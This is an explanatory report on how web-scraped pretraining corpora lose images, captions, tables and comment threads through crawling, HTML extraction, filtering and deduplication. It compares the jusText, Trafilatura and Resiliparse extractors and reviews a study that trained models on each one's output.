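# What web-scraped training text loses when images and discussion threads are removed

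## How a web page becomes training text

Large language models are programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. They acquire most of their general knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and the largest share of the text for this stage comes from the web. A web page can contain pictures, captions, tables and menus, and often a discussion in which readers answer the author and one another. Before a model can train on the page, developers convert it into a single sequence of characters. This conversion removes the pictures, and often also the comments or the arrangement that shows who replied to whom.

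It is unclear which of these losses researchers have measured, and whether the losses change what a model learns about disputed subjects, where the evidence may be in a chart and the rebuttal in a comment. Arguments over the risks of AI make a good test case because much of that debate has taken place on forums and blogs. No published study appears to have traced the whole process, from the deletion of a thread to a change in a model's answer. Researchers have measured individual steps, but the connections between them are inferred.

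### Crawling and extraction

In an invented example, a blog post argues that a new AI system is dangerous. It has a chart halfway down and forty comments at the bottom. One commenter objects that the chart's axis is misleading, and the author concedes the point in a reply.

A crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, first has to reach the post. Some AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected web pages since 2007 and releases them in snapshots, each from a separate crawl. The archive holds more than 250 billion pages, but *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, warns that it is "not a representative sample of the web".

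The crawler saves HTML, the code a browser uses to build the page. For an image, the HTML contains only the file's address and sometimes alt text, a written description of the image. The HTML includes comments if the server sent them with the page. If a script loads them after the page opens, the crawler will usually miss them.

Common Crawl then offers the result in several formats. *FLUX* (2026) lists WARC files, which preserve the raw response and its HTML; WET files, which contain plain text extracted from that HTML; and WAT files, which store metadata. A developer who starts from WET rather than WARC loses headings, tables, text styles, bullet lists and images, as Norlund, Isbister and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWEb*, which describes a corpus of Scandinavian web text. WET files still include the words of menus, sidebars and advertisements. A WET file of the invented post would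 probably also contain the forty comments, run together with the navigation links and with no reliable sign of which comment replies to which.

Developers who start from WARC run an extractor, a program that turns a page's HTML into plain text or into Markdown, a light notation for headings, lists and tables. The extractor should keep the main content and drop the rest, known as boilerplate. For RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, wanted the main content without "menus, headers, footers, and ads among others". That description leaves open whether comments count as main content. Norlund and colleagues told their annotators to keep user comments on blogs and article pages. They started from the WARC files to preserve structure, but their conversion to Markdown removed every image and link.

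An extractor may damage the content it keeps. In *AICC*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe formulas that turn into raw typesetting commands or vanish, code that loses its indentation, and complex tables that collapse into unstructured strings. Extraction can also lose whole pages. *RefinedGAW* (2026) reports that, in a corpus of German academic websites, failed extraction and a 300-character minimum together removed 1.09 billion of 1.88 billion HTML captures, or 58%. Some of those captures presumably had little text to begin with, so 58% is an upper limit on the share that the extractor wrongly lost.

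### Which corpora used which tool

Three open-source extractors account for most of the recent English corpora: Trafilatura, Resiliparse and jusText. Older corpora took the WET text as it came.

| Corpus | Starting files | Extractor |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (2019) | WET | None beyond Common Crawl's own |
| Dolma (2024) | WET | None beyond Common Crawl's own |
| RefinedWeb (2023) | WARC | Trafilatura |
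| FineWeb (2024) | WARC | Trafilatura |
| DCLM (2024) | WARC | Resiliparse |
| Nemotron-CC (2024) | WARC | jusText |

Recent papers disagree about how Dolma's web text was extracted. Ma and colleagues say that Dolma, like DCLM, used Resiliparse, while Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, say that it used WET files, as C4 did. Dolma's own datasheet, the structured description that accompanies the corpus, confirms that it used WET files. For the Common Crawl portion, the first processing step it lists is Common Crawl's own conversion of all HTML to plain text, through "WET files generation". Soldaini and colleagues then ran that text through CCNet, an existing pipeline for WET archives. The confusion may come from a successor corpus, Dolma 3, whose developers did use Resiliparse, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

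A pipeline that starts from WET still has to remove menus. CCNet does this by comparing paragraphs across groups of files within a snapshot and deleting those that recur. For Dolma, this step removed about 70% of paragraphs, most of them headers and navigation. It would probably also delete stock comments like "Thanks for sharing", though it would keep distinctive ones.

Good experimental evidence supported the move from WET to WARC. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper on DCLM, applied the same quality rules to three extractions of Common Crawl and trained models on each. Models trained on Trafilatura or Resiliparse text scored at least 2.5 points higher on CORE, an average over 22 test tasks, than those trained on WET text. Penedo and colleagues found the same for FineWeb in an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of the data or training and holds the rest fixed.

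Teams chose among the extractors for more practical reasons. The DCLM team preferred Resiliparse because it ran eight times faster than Trafilatura with similar results. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA chose jusText because it yielded 28.6% more high-quality tokens (words or pieces of words) than Trafilatura. Neither team gave the survival of comments or images as a reason, and scores on general knowledge and commonsense tests would be a poor way to detect it.

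### Filters, duplicates and the final mixture

After extraction, the page is a document that later stages mostly keep or discard whole. Many pipelines filter by language early, using a small classifier to score how likely the text is to be in a given language. RefinedWeb dropped documents whose best language score was below 0.65 and kept only English, while Dolma accepted anything with an English score of at least 0.5.

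Quality filters then remove whole documents or single lines from the extracted text. Some are simple rules. C4, for example, deletes lines that lack closing punctuation, a rule that alone removed around 30% of tokens when Penedo and colleagues tried it on FineWeb. Others are classifiers that score how closely a document resembles text the developers prefer. Soldaini and colleagues dislike the word "quality" because they consider the criteria "inherently ideological". Both kinds of filter use only the extracted text, not the original page. A common rule rejects documents under 50 words, so if a page consists of a chart, a one-line caption and a long discussion, and the extractor drops the discussion, the filter may reject the whole document.

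Deduplication removes repeated text. Exact methods catch identical documents; fuzzy ones catch near-copies. FineWeb's developers used a fuzzy method named MinHash. It breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences, condenses the set of sequences into 112 numbers, and arranges these in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. If the documents have a fraction *s* of their combined sequences in common, the probability of a match is

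1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which comes to about 77% at *s* = 0.75 and about 5% at *s* = 0.5. From each cluster of duplicates the program keeps one document at random.

This can cause comments to be lost. Suppose a crawl captures the blog post at two addresses, once as 1,000 words without comments and once with 200 words of comments added, and the extractor keeps both versions intact. The two versions share about 83% of their sequences, so the formula gives a match probability of over 97%. If they match, the version with comments has an even chance of being deleted. This example is calculated from the published settings, and how often such pairs occur on the web is unknown.

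Finally, developers combine the surviving web documents with other sources into a training mixture. Su and colleagues used 73% English Common Crawl text and 27% code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia in most of their experiments. The main pretraining mixture in *Olmo 3* has 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. Developers can also repeat sources they value. One Dolma mixture included papers, encyclopedias and books twice. Because mixtures draw on other sources, material lost from a web page may still reach the model, for example when a corpus takes Reddit posts from a separate data dump.

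### The scale of removal

*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full counts for a corpus that the company Essential AI made from 101 Common Crawl snapshots.

| Stage | Removed at this stage | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text from 101 snapshots | – | 248.4 |
| Exact duplicates within a snapshot | 32.1% | 168.7 |
| Exact duplicates across snapshots | 45.6% | 91.7 |
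| Near-duplicates within a snapshot | 23.1% | 70.5 |
| Language filter | 50.8% | 34.8 |
| Quality filters | 32.1% | 23.6 |

In all, 90.5% of the documents went. It would be a mistake to read this as nine-tenths of the web failing a quality test. Of the 224.8 billion documents removed, about 79% were copies or near-copies, 16% fell to the language filter, and only 5% to the quality filters. (Some steps ran in parallel, so the authors estimated the rate for each step on a subset.)

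These shares also depend on the order of the stages, since the first stage has the most to remove. Penedo and colleagues put the language filter near the start of the RefinedWeb pipeline, and 48% of the original documents remained after extraction and language identification. Further filters cut that to 23% before deduplication. The whole pipeline removed nearly 90%, a similar total despite the different order.

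For images and comments, where the table starts counting matters more than its total. Hojel and colleagues began counting after Resiliparse had run, so the table leaves out pages that failed at extraction and anything missing from the pages that survived. If the blog post lost its chart and all forty comments before the count began, it still counts as one document, and if it passes every filter, it is one of the 23.6 billion.

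### What developers can restore

Language filters, quality filters and deduplication only select from the text that the extractor produced, so they can't restore anything it left out. A developer who saves the extractor's output before filtering can easily reverse a filtering decision, and some have published that output. Li and colleagues released DCLM-Pool, which contains 200 billion extracted documents with no filtering. The second version of the RedPajama corpus similarly covers 84 snapshots, with the results of various filters attached as labels. Nemotron-CC's developers sorted documents into five quality levels, which lets a user adjust the proportions later. If a quality filter rejected the blog post, anyone with the pool can loosen the threshold and recover it.

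If the extractor dropped the comments, the pool contains the post without them, and changing the threshold will not restore them. Someone has to extract the page again from the WARC file, as Li and colleagues did at scale when they compared extractors. Soldaini and colleagues note that users can find the original HTML through the identifiers in Dolma, but they kept only the plain text of Common Crawl themselves because they lacked space. FineWeb's developers describe custom extraction as relatively costly. Extracting the page again would not recover the chart, because the WARC file contains only the image's address, and the image may no longer be there.

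### Four kinds of loss

The blog post could thus lose its argument in four distinct ways, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Some content never enters the archive. The crawler may not visit the site, or it may save a post before the script has loaded the comments. Comparing two corpora built from the same crawl cannot reveal these omissions, so a researcher would need an independent record of what the site displayed.

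Other content is in the HTML, but the extractor removes it. This loss is easier to study because a person can compare the page with the extractor's output and mark what should have been kept. The result depends on what that person marks, so an annotator who regards comments as boilerplate will give full credit to an extractor that deletes them.

Some content survives but loses its structure. The meaning of a comment in a thread depends partly on which comment it answers. To put a branching thread into a text file, a developer has to choose a serialization, a way of laying it out as one sequence. Tables raise the same problem. A word count may show no loss, because the file can contain both a reader's objection and the author's concession. But if they are thirty comments apart with nothing to connect them, "You're right, I'll fix it" could be an answer to anyone.

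The last kind consists of documents that filters remove after extraction. Developers' published counts mostly cover this kind because they know which documents they had before and after filtering. Readers can learn little about disputed subjects from a total unless someone breaks it down by topic and type of page. Deduplication also complicates the count, since the text of a deleted copy may remain in another document.

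## How extraction tools treat comments and images

JusText, Trafilatura and Resiliparse differ in how they recognise main content. Each element of an HTML page has a tag that gives its type, such as `p` for a paragraph or `nav` for a navigation menu. Many elements also have a class or id, a label such as "sidebar" or "comments" that the site's designers chose. JusText classifies blocks mostly by their text. The other two depend more on tags and labels, so they may remove a comment that jusText keeps, or keep one that it removes.

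### How each tool selects text

JusText, the oldest of the three, cuts a page into blocks and classifies each one as main content or boilerplate. According to Li and colleagues, it uses features such as the block's length, link density and stopword frequency. Link density is the share of the text inside links, which is high in a menu. Stopwords are very common words such as "the", "of" and "that", which are frequent in full sentences but rare in lists of product names. JusText classifies a long block with few links and many stopwords as main content.

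jusText was designed to build linguistic resources, according to the evaluation page in Trafilatura's documentation, so it mainly preserves text in full sentences. Li and colleagues found that it generally removes tables and often omits code blocks. None of its three features identifies a comment. It should keep a reader's long, careful objection, which resembles an article paragraph on those features, but it is more likely to remove "Source?" for being too short. This is an inference from jusText's rules, as Li and colleagues did not count comments.

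Trafilatura combines its own rules with two older tools, one of them jusText. Barbaresi (2021), in *Trafilatura*, describes a cascade, and Trafilatura's source code gives the order of the steps:

1. The program strips unwanted elements from the page and sets aside a backup copy.
2. If comments are on, it searches for elements whose labels match common names for comment sections. It copies the text of the first section that yields any and deletes that section from the working page.
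3. It searches for the article in the same way, with patterns such as the id "entry-content", and discards parts in which links make up too much of the text.
4. It runs readability-lxml and jusText as fallbacks, compares their output with its own, and picks a winner largely by length.
5. If the result is still too short, it collects whatever text it can find in the original page. The threshold is 250 characters in the defaults of NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.trafilatura*, part of a toolkit for preparing training data.

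The program makes its backup before it deletes the comment section, and step 5 starts from the untouched page. Steps 4 and 5 therefore still have the comments in their input, and some comments could enter the main text even if a developer has switched comments off. The effect probably depends on which fallback's output the program uses, since Readability-style tools score blocks by their labels and jusText ignores such labels. turbohtml's *Finding the main content* describes one label-based scheme, in which a label such as "article" adds 25 points, "comment" subtracts 25, and the program drops many comment blocks outright.

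Resiliparse is simpler. It applies tag rules and text patterns in a single compiled program, with no fallback. By default it returns all the visible text on a page. According to its manual, *HTML2Text*, setting `main_content=True` makes it remove navigation blocks, sidebars, footers, some advertisements and whatever invisible elements it can detect. The manual's example is a small page with a two-item menu, a heading, a line of text, an image and a copyright footer. Resiliparse removes the menu and footer but keeps the image's alt text, "Some image", as an ordinary line.

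How well rules like these work depends on the site's markup. *246*, a set of notes from the open model-building project Marin, reports that Resiliparse keeps noise inside a content tag but discards material inside a tag such as `aside`, which marks side content. Resiliparse may therefore keep one site's comment section and drop an identical-looking one on another site because the two sites use different tags.

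### Options and defaults

| Content | Trafilatura | Resiliparse |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate removal | Always on | Off (`main_content=False`) |
| Comments | On (`include_comments=True`) | Unset (`comments=None`) |
| Images | Off (`include_images=False`) | No option |
| Alt text | Only as part of an image | Sources conflict |
| Tables | On (`include_tables=True`) | No separate option |

The Trafilatura column comes from Trafilatura's *Core functions*. By default, Trafilatura includes comments if it detects the comment section, although people often describe extractors as tools that throw comments away. The comments appear after the article, separated by a line break and with no heading.

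Trafilatura flattens comment threads. The comment routine in its source code goes through every element of the section, clears its attributes and adds its text to a single list. A reply nested three levels deep looks the same as a new comment, so the extracted text may not show whom it answers. Commenters' names may also be lost, because the routine does not accept `div` elements, the generic containers that many sites use for the line with the author's name. A note in the code mentions "trouble" with such a line.

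Trafilatura's image option, labelled experimental in its documentation, keeps an image's address, title and alt text. It discards the whole element if it finds no usable image address, so a good description can be lost because of a broken or unusual link. With images off, Trafilatura has no separate option to keep the alt text. It also prunes elements that it associates with images, which may remove a caption if the site has marked it as part of the figure.

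Resiliparse's two official pages, both titled *HTML2Text*, give different defaults for alt text. The manual lists it as on, but the API reference shows `alt_texts=False`. The pages may describe different versions. According to the API reference, the `comments` option is used to "treat comment sections as main content", and its default is `None`. In Python, `None` often has the same effect as false, but programmers also use it to mean that the program should choose a value itself.

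Both tools have trouble with tables. Li and colleagues observed that Trafilatura converts them to Markdown but sometimes loses the contents of cells, while Resiliparse puts spaces between cells and sometimes merges columns. The notes in *246* also describe stray vertical bars from Trafilatura and run-together text from Resiliparse.

### The settings behind known corpora

Hugging Face, which built FineWeb, reports running Trafilatura with `favour_precision=True`. This setting is meant to make the output more accurate by returning less text. It applies stricter link-density tests, removes more kinds of element and skips the rescue in step 5. It also removes comment sections before the program looks for the article.

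Precision mode does not decide what happens to comments that the program has already collected in step 2. If datatrove, Hugging Face's processing library, leaves `include_comments` at its default, FineWeb's documents can end with flattened comments. If it passes `False`, precision mode deletes the comment sections it recognises. A team that chose precision mode probably turned comments off as well, but the published setting does not confirm this. FineWeb is more likely to lack images, because image extraction is off by default. Even if it were turned on, the text would contain only an address and a description for each image.

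It is equally unclear whether DCLM contains blog comments. Li and colleagues report that its developers ran Resiliparse with `main_content=True` and do not mention the `comments` option. The manual does not list comment sections among the things the main-content setting removes, and the separate option suggests that the two choices are independent. The answer therefore depends on how version 0.14.5, which the developers used, behaved when `comments` was left unset. Anyone could check by running that version on a page with a labelled comment section.

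Li and colleagues extracted the same pages again with Trafilatura and jusText, using default arguments for both. Their Trafilatura text should therefore include the comments that the tool recognised, but FineWeb, which was also extracted with Trafilatura, may not include them. Readers can't tell whether a corpus has comments just from knowing that it was extracted with Trafilatura.

The Resiliparse wrapper in NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse* sets `main_content=True` and `alt_texts=False` by default, so a developer who keeps those settings gets no image descriptions. It also requires a stopword density of at least 0.32, which a table or short caption may well not reach.

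Marin's *Dataset Card* describes different choices for different sources. The Marin team kept the question-and-answer structure of Stack Exchange pages and added separators between posts, but removed figure captions from HTML research papers "to reduce noise". A caption is often the only prose that explains how to read a chart, so once the image is gone, deleting the caption removes the best remaining evidence of what the chart showed.

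### One constructed page

The following page is invented, and so are the expected outputs, which come from the documented rules and not from running the tools. The headline is "Oversight of AI agents is falling behind". The article has two paragraphs:

> Companies now let AI agents work for hours before anyone checks the results. As the chart shows, reported incidents rose fivefold in two years, and staff discovered most of them only after the work was finished. If this continues, nobody will be able to review what the agents have done, and a mistake could spread through many systems before anyone notices. Companies should shorten the runs until they can check the work adequately.

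A chart between the paragraphs has the alt text "Line chart: 10 incidents in 2024, 50 in 2026" and the caption "Reported incidents by year". A small table after the second paragraph gives the number of incidents and the number of agents in use, which rose from 2,000 in 2024 to 20,000 in 2026. Three nested comments follow. A reader objects that the count rose because there are ten times as many agents, and that the rate in the author's table has halved. The author accepts this and promises to correct the headline. Another reader replies to the author, "Please don't. Someone still has to deal with five times as many incidents."

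Trafilatura with its default settings should return something close to this, if its own extraction wins over the fallbacks and the site labels its comment section in a standard way:

```
Oversight of AI agents is falling behind
Companies now let AI agents work for hours before anyone checks the
results. As the chart shows, reported incidents rose fivefold in two
years, and staff discovered most of them only after the work was finished.
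If this continues, nobody will be able to review what the agents have
done, and a mistake could spread through many systems before anyone
notices it. Companies should shorten the runs until their checks catch up.
| Year | Incidents | Agents in use |
| 2024 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 2026 | 50 | 20,000 |
The count rose because there are ten times as many agents. Divide the
incidents by the agents in your own table and the rate has halved.
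True. I will correct the headline.
Please don't. Someone still has to deal with five times as many incidents.
```

The extracted text keeps every comment but doesn't mark where the article ends or show that its author wrote the second comment. A reader can work out the exchange only because it is short and in order. The chart mentioned in "As the chart shows" is missing, although the table happens to contain the same figures.

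The table below shows what should happen to each part under four configurations. The second Trafilatura column assumes precision mode with comments off, which may be how FineWeb's developers ran it.

| Part of the page | jusText | Trafilatura, defaults | Trafilatura, precision on, comments off | Resiliparse, `main_content=True` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
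| Alt text | Lost | Lost | Lost | Depends on `alt_texts` |
| Caption | Probably lost | Depends on markup | Depends on markup | Probably kept |
| Table | Lost | Kept as Markdown | Kept as Markdown | Kept, with spaces between cells |
| Rebuttal | Probably kept | Kept | Lost | Depends on `comments` and markup |
| Author's reply | Uncertain, very short | Kept | Lost | Depends on `comments` and markup |
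| Who answers whom | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost, or at most a list bullet |

All four configurations drop the chart but keep the sentence about it. Only Resiliparse with alt text on would supply the chart's numbers near that sentence, as a separate line between the paragraphs.

The tools differ more in how they treat the argument itself. JusText probably deletes the table but keeps the rebuttal that refers the author to "your own table". Trafilatura with comments off does the reverse, leaving the numbers that undermine the headline. A model could work out the falling rate from the table's two rows, but the text would not show a person making the objection and the author accepting it.

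### What benchmarks count as main content

An extraction benchmark compares a tool's output with a reference text that people have marked as correct. Precision is the share of the output that belongs to the reference, recall is the share of the reference that appears in the output, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the constructed page, the best tool depends on whether the annotator put the comments in the reference. Suppose that comments make up a fraction *c* of the article and comments together. If the reference excludes them, a tool that returns everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1 − *c*. If the reference includes them, a tool that returns only the article has the two values the other way round. In both cases the tool scores

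2(1 − *c*) / (2 − *c*)

while its rival scores a perfect 1. At *c* = 0.48 the lower score is about 0.68. Two tools can thus swap places without any change to either program.

In 2023, Bevendorff and colleagues combined eight older datasets into one benchmark and defined main content to exclude user comments, according to *Multilingual Evaluation of Main Content Extractors for Web Pages* (Bournonville, Dias and colleagues, 2025). But the reference texts for one of the eight, Dragnet, included comments. Bournonville and colleagues removed these comments, which made up 48% of the reference text by character count, and scored four tools before and after.

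| Tool | F1 with comments in the reference | F1 without them |
|---|---|---|
| Trafilatura | 0.839 | 0.861 |
| Readability | 0.806 | 0.896 |
| Boilerpipe | 0.773 | 0.838 |
| html_text (returns the whole page) | 0.604 | 0.501 |

When comments were removed from the reference text, Readability overtook Trafilatura, and html_text, which keeps comments along with everything else, fell further behind. The researchers consider this version the fairer test because extractors generally leave comments out by default, but Trafilatura's documented default is to include them. Trafilatura's precision fell from 0.916 to 0.858, while Readability's fell only from 0.929 to 0.916. Trafilatura's larger drop is consistent with it having returned some of the comments, which now counted as errors.

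CETD and CleanEval also included comments in their reference texts, but lacked the labels needed to remove them cleanly, so Bournonville and colleagues left both datasets out. Older results that average over all eight datasets therefore combine some that count comments as text to extract with others that don't.

Other benchmarks have different rules for comments. Barbaresi tested tools on 500 documents, most of them German, and described the text to extract as the central part of the page, with comments optional. About three short passages per page were marked as wanted or unwanted, so comments affected the score only where one of those passages came from a comment. SWEb's annotators, by contrast, had to keep comments.

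News benchmarks have a narrower target. *Fundus* (2024) presents a tool with hand-written rules for individual publishers, and its annotators copied out the text of each article for the benchmark. On these pages, Trafilatura reached an average F1 of 89.8 out of 100 and jusText 87.0. Both tools therefore extract news articles well, but these scores are weak evidence of how they handle pages where readers' replies matter as much as the article. *PACE* (2026), also about news, tests the extraction of images and tables as well as text, but compares its tool only with Trafilatura. PACE trains on pages from each publisher beforehand, while Trafilatura runs unchanged, so a better score for PACE would not show how a general tool could do the same across the whole web.

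The best evidence on discussions comes from *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark that reports scores by page type. The systems it scores include rs-trafilatura (a variant of Trafilatura) and MinerU (which uses a language model).

| Page type | Pages | rs-trafilatura | MinerU | Resiliparse | Three other leading systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 793 | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.871 | 0.880 to 0.924 |
| Forum | 113 | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.758 | 0.520 to 0.589 |
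| Product | 119 | 0.670 | 0.619 | 0.608 | 0.464 to 0.562 |

Resiliparse has the lowest score of the six tools on articles, but on forums it scores at least 0.169 higher than the bottom three. The posts are the main content of a forum page, so rules that look for one long central text can easily discard most of them. The gap in scores suggests that the choice of tool matters far more for forums than for articles, although 113 pages is a small sample.

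Overall averages hide differences between page types because articles dominate the sample. Resiliparse scored slightly higher than Trafilatura on the benchmark's development set (0.797 to 0.791), but Trafilatura scored higher on the test set (0.841 to 0.817). Webis (2023), the research group that develops Resiliparse, had already urged other researchers not to report single numbers and called for new datasets.

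Because the reference is plain text, even a perfect forum score would not show whether a tool preserved the reply structure. Li and colleagues point out that higher benchmark scores do not reliably lead to better models either.

### Arguments for and against removing comments

Developers have sensible reasons to leave comments out. Many comment sections contain spam, stock phrases and insults, and repeat interface text such as "Reply" and "Report" dozens of times on a page. Extracting more text can also bring in more boilerplate. In *WCXB*, Resiliparse recovered 74.5% of the passages that annotators required, compared with 69.5% for Trafilatura, but let through 22.8% of the unwanted ones. This trade-off is not fixed, however, since rs-trafilatura recovered 75.6% and let through only 9.6%.

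Privacy is a more serious objection to keeping comments. People who post under their own names about an illness or an employer may not expect the text to end up in a training corpus. Li and colleagues warn that better extraction can capture more personal information and toxic material. A filter can look for email addresses and slurs, but it will miss a life story told in ordinary words. Dropping the comments removes these risks from the comment section but not from the article.

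Bournonville and colleagues adopt the definition that excludes discussion, but they concede that discussion is central on some sites. Comments made up nearly half of Dragnet's reference text, so excluding them can discard a lot of writing. Some comments correct the article. On the constructed page, a reader makes the best point against the headline, and a corpus that keeps articles but drops comments would systematically favour whoever wrote the post. Li and colleagues also say wider coverage could reduce gaps in what models can do.

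Spam is a weaker reason to delete comment sections than it first appears, because it only counts against bad comments. An extractor that deletes a section by its label removes spam and rebuttals together, whereas a later filter can separate them, at least roughly. Bournonville and colleagues did not report how much of the text they removed from Dragnet was spam and how much was argument, and without such a figure nobody can say how much valuable text the usual rule discards. The case for keeping discussion is much stronger for forums, because little else is on the page.

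## Three extractors compared: the Apple and Stanford study

Li and colleagues at Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington studied two things that extraction benchmarks do not show: which pages reach the finished corpus, and what a model learns from them. For *Beyond a Single Extractor*, they ran jusText, Trafilatura and Resiliparse on the same raw pages, put each version through the same filters, and trained models on the results.

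The models scored about the same on standard tests regardless of which extractor supplied their training text. But most of the surviving pages survived under only one extractor, and the models differed greatly in how well they answered questions about tables.

### The design

Jeffrey Li had also led the DCLM project, and the new study reused its pages, filters and training recipe. The team extracted the text afresh from the WARC files with each tool, then ran the DCLM pipeline separately on each version:

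1. Simple rules taken from RefinedWeb remove spam and other unsuitable documents.
2. A Bloom filter, a compact record of text already seen, removes documents and paragraphs that largely repeat earlier ones.
3. A fastText classifier, which scores a document by its words and pairs of words, keeps the highest-scoring 11%. It favours text that reads like an explanation or an answer to a question.

The models had 1.4 billion or 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and were trained on 29 billion to 276 billion tokens. The architecture and settings stayed fixed at each scale, so a consistent difference in scores should come from the text.

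### Which pages survive

Of the pages that survived filtering under at least one extractor, 61% survived under only one. The filters were identical, but each extractor produced different text for them to process.

Many filter rules depend on proportions. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) lists a line punctuation threshold of 0.12, which in effect rejects a document if fewer than 12% of its lines end in a punctuation mark. Suppose a page has five paragraphs of prose and a menu of 40 short lines. If the extractor keeps the menu, only 5 of 45 lines (11%) end in punctuation and the page fails. The page passes if another extractor removes the menu.

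Sometimes the filters receive the wrong text. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a news story about climate change and water in Africa for which Resiliparse returned the site's list of trending headlines and missed the article. Any later filter would have evaluated the headlines instead. On a page from a software manual, Resiliparse dropped the bulleted list that made up most of the text and kept the words "For example:" followed by navigation links.

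Gowtham and colleagues measured how much the choice of extractor affects filtering. The same set of filters kept 50% of the tokens from jusText, 43% from Trafilatura and 19% from Resiliparse. These percentages appear to be shares of each tool's own output. JusText has already discarded most short blocks with few stopwords, so the filters have less to remove.

No extractor has a fixed yield. Su and colleagues, who used a different classifier to judge quality, got more high-quality text from jusText than from Trafilatura. Li and colleagues found the reverse at their smallest scale, where Trafilatura yielded 27 billion tokens, jusText 25 billion and Resiliparse 39 billion. Their choice of pages may have favored Resiliparse. They describe the pages as those corresponding to DCLM's reproduction of RefinedWeb. If those pages had already passed filters as Resiliparse text, the other two tools started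 at a disadvantage.

The differences between extractors also vary by website. For each domain with at least 50 surviving pages, Li and colleagues calculated the largest share that came from a single extractor. If the extractors did equally well on a site, each would supply about a third. For 26.7% of domains, one extractor supplied at least 60% of the surviving pages, and for 7.6% it supplied at least 80%. A developer who uses one extractor for the whole web may therefore lose most of what another would have kept from some sites.

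Li and colleagues do not report which kinds of site these lopsided domains are. They could plausibly be forums, since Resiliparse scored much higher than Trafilatura on forums in *WCXB*, but nobody has checked. *WCXB* attributes low forum scores to tools treating comment-related labels as signs of boilerplate.

The 61% figure probably overstates how much the tools disagree about content. Because the cutoff is strict, a small difference between versions can move a page from just inside the top 11% to just outside it. Separate deduplication runs can also keep different copies of the same article, which then count as different pages. It would help to know how much the surviving pages change after a trivial alteration, such as a slightly different setting in one extractor, but the study doesn't test this.

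A page that fails a filter under one extractor may still be good. Yu and colleagues used a language model to assess 5,000 pages and found that 31% to 65% of the pages that common filter rules dropped were worth keeping, depending on the rule.

### Combining the extractors

To remedy this, Li and colleagues proposed running all three extractors and pooling the surviving pages. If several versions of a page survive, the pool keeps one. In the higher-yielding variant, the Resiliparse version takes priority, then Trafilatura's, then jusText's.

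The team reports that this yields up to 71% more tokens than Resiliparse alone, but for that result they also relaxed the classifier's cutoff for Trafilatura and jusText from the top 11% to the top 15%. The table shows the results for the largest training runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Source of text | Cutoff | Tokens (billions) | Gain | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
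| Resiliparse | Top 11% | 386 | – | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| Resiliparse | Top 15% | 540 | 40% | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| Resiliparse | Top 18% | 650 | 68% | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| All three | Top 11% for each | 565 | 46% | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| All three | Top 11% for Resiliparse, 15% for the others | 662 | 71% | 47.6 | 50.8 |

With equal cutoffs the gain is

565 / 386 − 1 = 46%

Of the 276 billion extra tokens in the headline result, 179 billion come from combining the extractors and 97 billion from the looser cutoffs.

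Some of the extra text is duplicated. If pages A and B are near-copies, deduplication might delete A from the Resiliparse version and B from the jusText version, leaving both in the pool. When Li and colleagues deduplicated their pools again, the token counts fell by 7% to 8%, which reduced the maximum gain from 71% to 58%. The 58% still includes the effect of the looser cutoffs. For two smaller pools, they also published counts after further deduplication with equal cutoffs. The gains were 36% (from 39 to 53 billion tokens) and 37% (from 193 to 265 billion), which are the fairest estimates of what the extra extractors add.

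A developer who wants more text could also relax the cutoff for Resiliparse. At around 650 billion tokens, pooling looks better than relaxing the cutoff, with an MMLU score of 50.8 against 47.4. At around 550 billion, the two approaches score about the same. Each score comes from a single training run, and pooling still scored two points lower on MMLU than the smallest corpus.

The extra text helps most when text is scarce. In another experiment, the team gave the smaller model only a quarter of the raw pages but trained it for five times as long as in the main runs. With Resiliparse alone, the model went through its text 15 times and scored 30.8 on CORE. With the largest pool, it went through the text about nine times and scored 33.5. With the full set of raw pages, the advantage nearly disappeared.

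Pooling recovers lost pages but does not repair damaged pages that were kept. If the Resiliparse version of a blog post lacks the comments and the Trafilatura version has them, the version without comments is kept because Resiliparse comes first in the priority order. A developer who wanted to keep discussion could reverse the order for particular sites or merge the two versions.

### Similar average scores

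On CORE, 0 means random guessing and 100 means a perfect score. Neither model size produced a clear winner.

| Extractor | 1.4B model, 29B tokens | 6.9B model, 138B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 28.5 | 42.6 |
| Trafilatura | 29.6 | 41.9 |
| jusText | 29.3 | 41.2 |

Li and colleagues repeated two of the small runs because random choices, such as the order of the documents, can change the score even when the training data is the same. Over three runs, Resiliparse averaged 28.3 (standard deviation 0.7) and Trafilatura averaged 28.6 (standard deviation 1.0). Trafilatura's lead shrank from 1.1 points in the first run to 0.3, well within the uncertainty of about 0.7 that these deviations imply. The team could not afford to repeat the larger runs, so jusText's lower score at 6.9 billion parameters could be due to chance.

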